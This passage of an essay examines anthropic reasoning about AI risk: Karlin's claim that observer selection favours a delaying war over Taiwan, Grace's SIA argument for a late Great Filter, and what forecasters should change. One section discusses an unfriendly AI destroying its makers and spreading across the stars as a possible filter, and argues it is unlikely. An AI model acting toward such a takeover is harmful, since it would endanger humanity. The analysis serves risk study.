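- We should therefore expect a catastrophe short of extinction that delays AGI, such as a war over Taiwan or a pandemic that people blame on AI.

The rule about observer-moments is called the strong self-sampling assumption. According to *Anthropic Bias*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Bostrom eventually decided that it should replace the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

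An example with invented numbers shows how much Karlin's argument could matter. Suppose a war over Taiwan has a 20% chance on ordinary evidence, and that humanity survives AGI in 60% of futures with the war, because researchers gain time to make AI safe, and in 20% of futures without it. Out of 1,000 futures, humanity survives in 280, and the war happens in 120 of those. If we could assume that we live in one of the 280, the chance of war would rise from 20% to 43%.

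Whether we can assume this depends on how we count observers:

| Assumption | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence only | 20% |
| We certainly live in a world that survives | 43% |
| SIA, with no simulations of our time | 20% |
| SSA, with only people alive today in the reference class | 20% |
| SSA, with everyone who ever lives in the reference class | 11% |
| SIA, if each surviving world simulates our time nine times | 36% |

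SIA weights possible worlds by the number of people in our position, living in the 2020s before anyone has built AGI. About eight billion people are in that position whether or not AGI later kills everyone. Surviving worlds therefore gain no weight from the trillions of people born afterwards, and the chance of war stays at 20%.

With SSA and a reference class of everyone who ever lives, future people count against Karlin's conclusion. If surviving worlds have 200 trillion people and doomed ones 200 billion, a person in a surviving world is 1,000 times less likely to find herself this early. She should think she probably lives in a doomed world, and since most doomed worlds in the example have no war, the chance of war falls to 11%. Counting moments instead of people doesn't change this, because moments in the 2020s would be an equally tiny fraction of the total. *Doomsday Argument with Strong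 Self-Sampling Assumption* shows how pessimistic the wide reference class is, since with about 100 billion people before us, we should expect only about 100 billion after us.

Karlin's argument therefore works only if surviving worlds contain many additional copies of our period. He suggests that we might exist as "ancestor-simulations, or memories of future beings", but memories are poor candidates for such copies. Someone in the year 3000 who remembers or reads about the 2020s is having an experience of the year 3000, and would not mistake it for living in the 2020s.

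Detailed simulations could raise the chance of war, but there would have to be a lot of them. For someone who uses SSA with the wide class, just to bring the chance back up to 20%, people who seem to live in our time would need to make up as large a share of everyone in a surviving world as they do in a doomed one. In a doomed world that share is 4%, or eight billion of 200 billion people. In a surviving world of 200 trillion, 4% is eight trillion, or about 1,000 complete simulations of everyone now alive. Karlin also wonders whether simulated people would have any experiences. And if we are in a simulation, its makers could switch it off or change the course of history, so we could infer little from their survival about whether a war comes next.

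The assumptions about AI are easier to dispute on ordinary grounds. Karlin accepts that his conclusion doesn't follow if AGI is safe by default or many decades away. Even if he is right that early AGI is usually fatal, a war that delays it is only one way humanity could survive. In the example, 57% of surviving worlds never had the war. The same reasoning would also raise the probability of an international halt or a breakthrough in safety research, so it gives no reason to single out a war over Taiwan without separate evidence that war is the most likely way to get a delay.

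Karlin sees a possible sign of such selection in Taiwan, which makes the world's most advanced chips and which two great powers might fight over. But his own account of how the industry got there, taken from Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, includes an ordinary explanation. In the late 1960s, a Taiwanese minister welcomed American chip companies partly because they would give the United States a reason to keep defending the island, so the threat to Taiwan is part of the reason the factories are there.

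Two readers replied to Karlin on the forum LessWrong. One, Ape in the coat, called the idea magic under a new name. He wrote that nobody would believe that a psychic power of the soul protects civilisation from extinction, yet people take the same claim seriously once someone calls it an anthropic effect. He thought that a theory implying we live in a world of unbroken prophecy is probably wrong.

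The other reader, avturchin, answered that life on Earth has already survived four billion years of asteroids, supervolcanoes and changes in the Sun's brightness. He cited a geologist who counted four occasions when the planet nearly froze over and four when it nearly overheated. But those escapes differ from a future one, because we wouldn't be here if Earth had frozen permanently a billion years ago. We exist now whatever happens in 2030, so our existence gives no reason to expect a lucky escape that year.

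Avturchin also thought Karlin's five-year delay was far too short. As he understood the argument, the war would have to lead to a long period without advanced AI, in which far more people were born than in all the time before it. He estimated that this would take about 1,000 years at roughly our present level of civilisation, perhaps because drones kept destroying large data centres and chip factories. At today's birth rate, 140 billion people would be born in 1,000 years, compared with 0.7 billion in five. Karlin's version relies instead on people born after AGI, so a short delay would be enough if it made AGI safe.

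### Grace's argument for a late filter

The self-indication assumption (SIA) removes one argument for doom but supports another. Space near us looks lifeless, so very few planets can have produced a civilisation that spread visibly across the galaxy. The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever prevents this the Great Filter. It might be a step humanity has already passed, such as the origin of life, or one still ahead.

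In *SIA doomsday*, Katja Grace, who later led the AI Impacts surveys, argued that it probably lies ahead. She imagined three equally likely worlds, each with three planets and three stages of life. Humanity is at the middle stage, and in every world just one planet reaches the last:

| Where the filter is | Planets that reach the first stage | Planets that reach our stage | Planets that reach the last stage |
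|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between the first stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| After our stage | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each world by the number of observers in our position. The odds are therefore 1 to 1 to 3, and the chance that the filter is still ahead rises from a third to 60%. With a million planets instead of three, a filter ahead would be almost certain.

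Hanson had relied on SIA to block the doomsday argument. In *Beware Future Filters*, he wrote that after reading Grace he had drastically increased his estimate of existential risk and was keener to improve refuges. Grace's later thesis, whose abstract appears in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), tested three rules for reasoning about one's own position. Two always implied that people underestimate the risk of extinction, while the result under the third, SSA, depended on the model's details. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raised an objection and then withdrew it.

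Even if the filter is ahead, it probably isn't an AI takeover. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) points out that an AI that destroyed its makers and then used the resources of other stars would be as visible as a civilisation using those resources. If most civilisations ended that way, we should see their AIs spreading, or the AIs should already have reached us. We see no such AIs, so a late filter would have to be something that also stops AI from spreading.

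The reply doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't try to expand, or to one that spreads so close to the speed of light that nobody could see it before it arrived. It also doesn't show that AI is safe, because the origin of life could be the step that keeps the galaxy empty, and AI could still kill every civilisation that gets as far as ours.

Simulations weaken Grace's argument more seriously. A civilisation that spread across a galaxy could simulate far more people in our apparent position than have ever lived on real planets. SIA would then favour worlds where some civilisations survive and run such simulations. In a comment on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, its author reports that SIA no longer implies doom once the model includes simulations. People who accept SIA can't easily dismiss simulations as far-fetched, because SIA gives great weight to even a small chance of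 trillions of extra observers.

### What a forecaster should change

Even Simpson's full 0.2% annual risk of extinction would hardly affect when transformative AI is likely to arrive, so a forecaster need not change her dates. In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.10 a year for AI, adding that risk lowers the chance of AI within ten years from 63.2% to 62.7%. The true effect would be smaller, because AI would cause some of those extinctions after it had arrived.

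The doomsday argument also barely distinguishes between dates within this century. If humanity ended in 2060 instead of 2030, about 4 billion more people would be born, only about 4% of everyone born so far. SSA therefore favours the earlier date, but so slightly that any real evidence about AI progress would outweigh it.

Grace's filter could come at any time before humans or their machines visibly colonise other stars, which might be centuries after transformative AI. Someone who accepts her argument should doubt that AI from Earth will ever spread across the galaxy, but has little reason to change a forecast about AI that automates coding.

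Karlin's argument could noticeably change a forecast, as in the rise from 20% to 43%, but only for someone who also believes that future civilisations will run enormous numbers of simulations of the 2020s. A forecaster who believes this should publish her estimate of a Taiwan war both with and without the adjustment.
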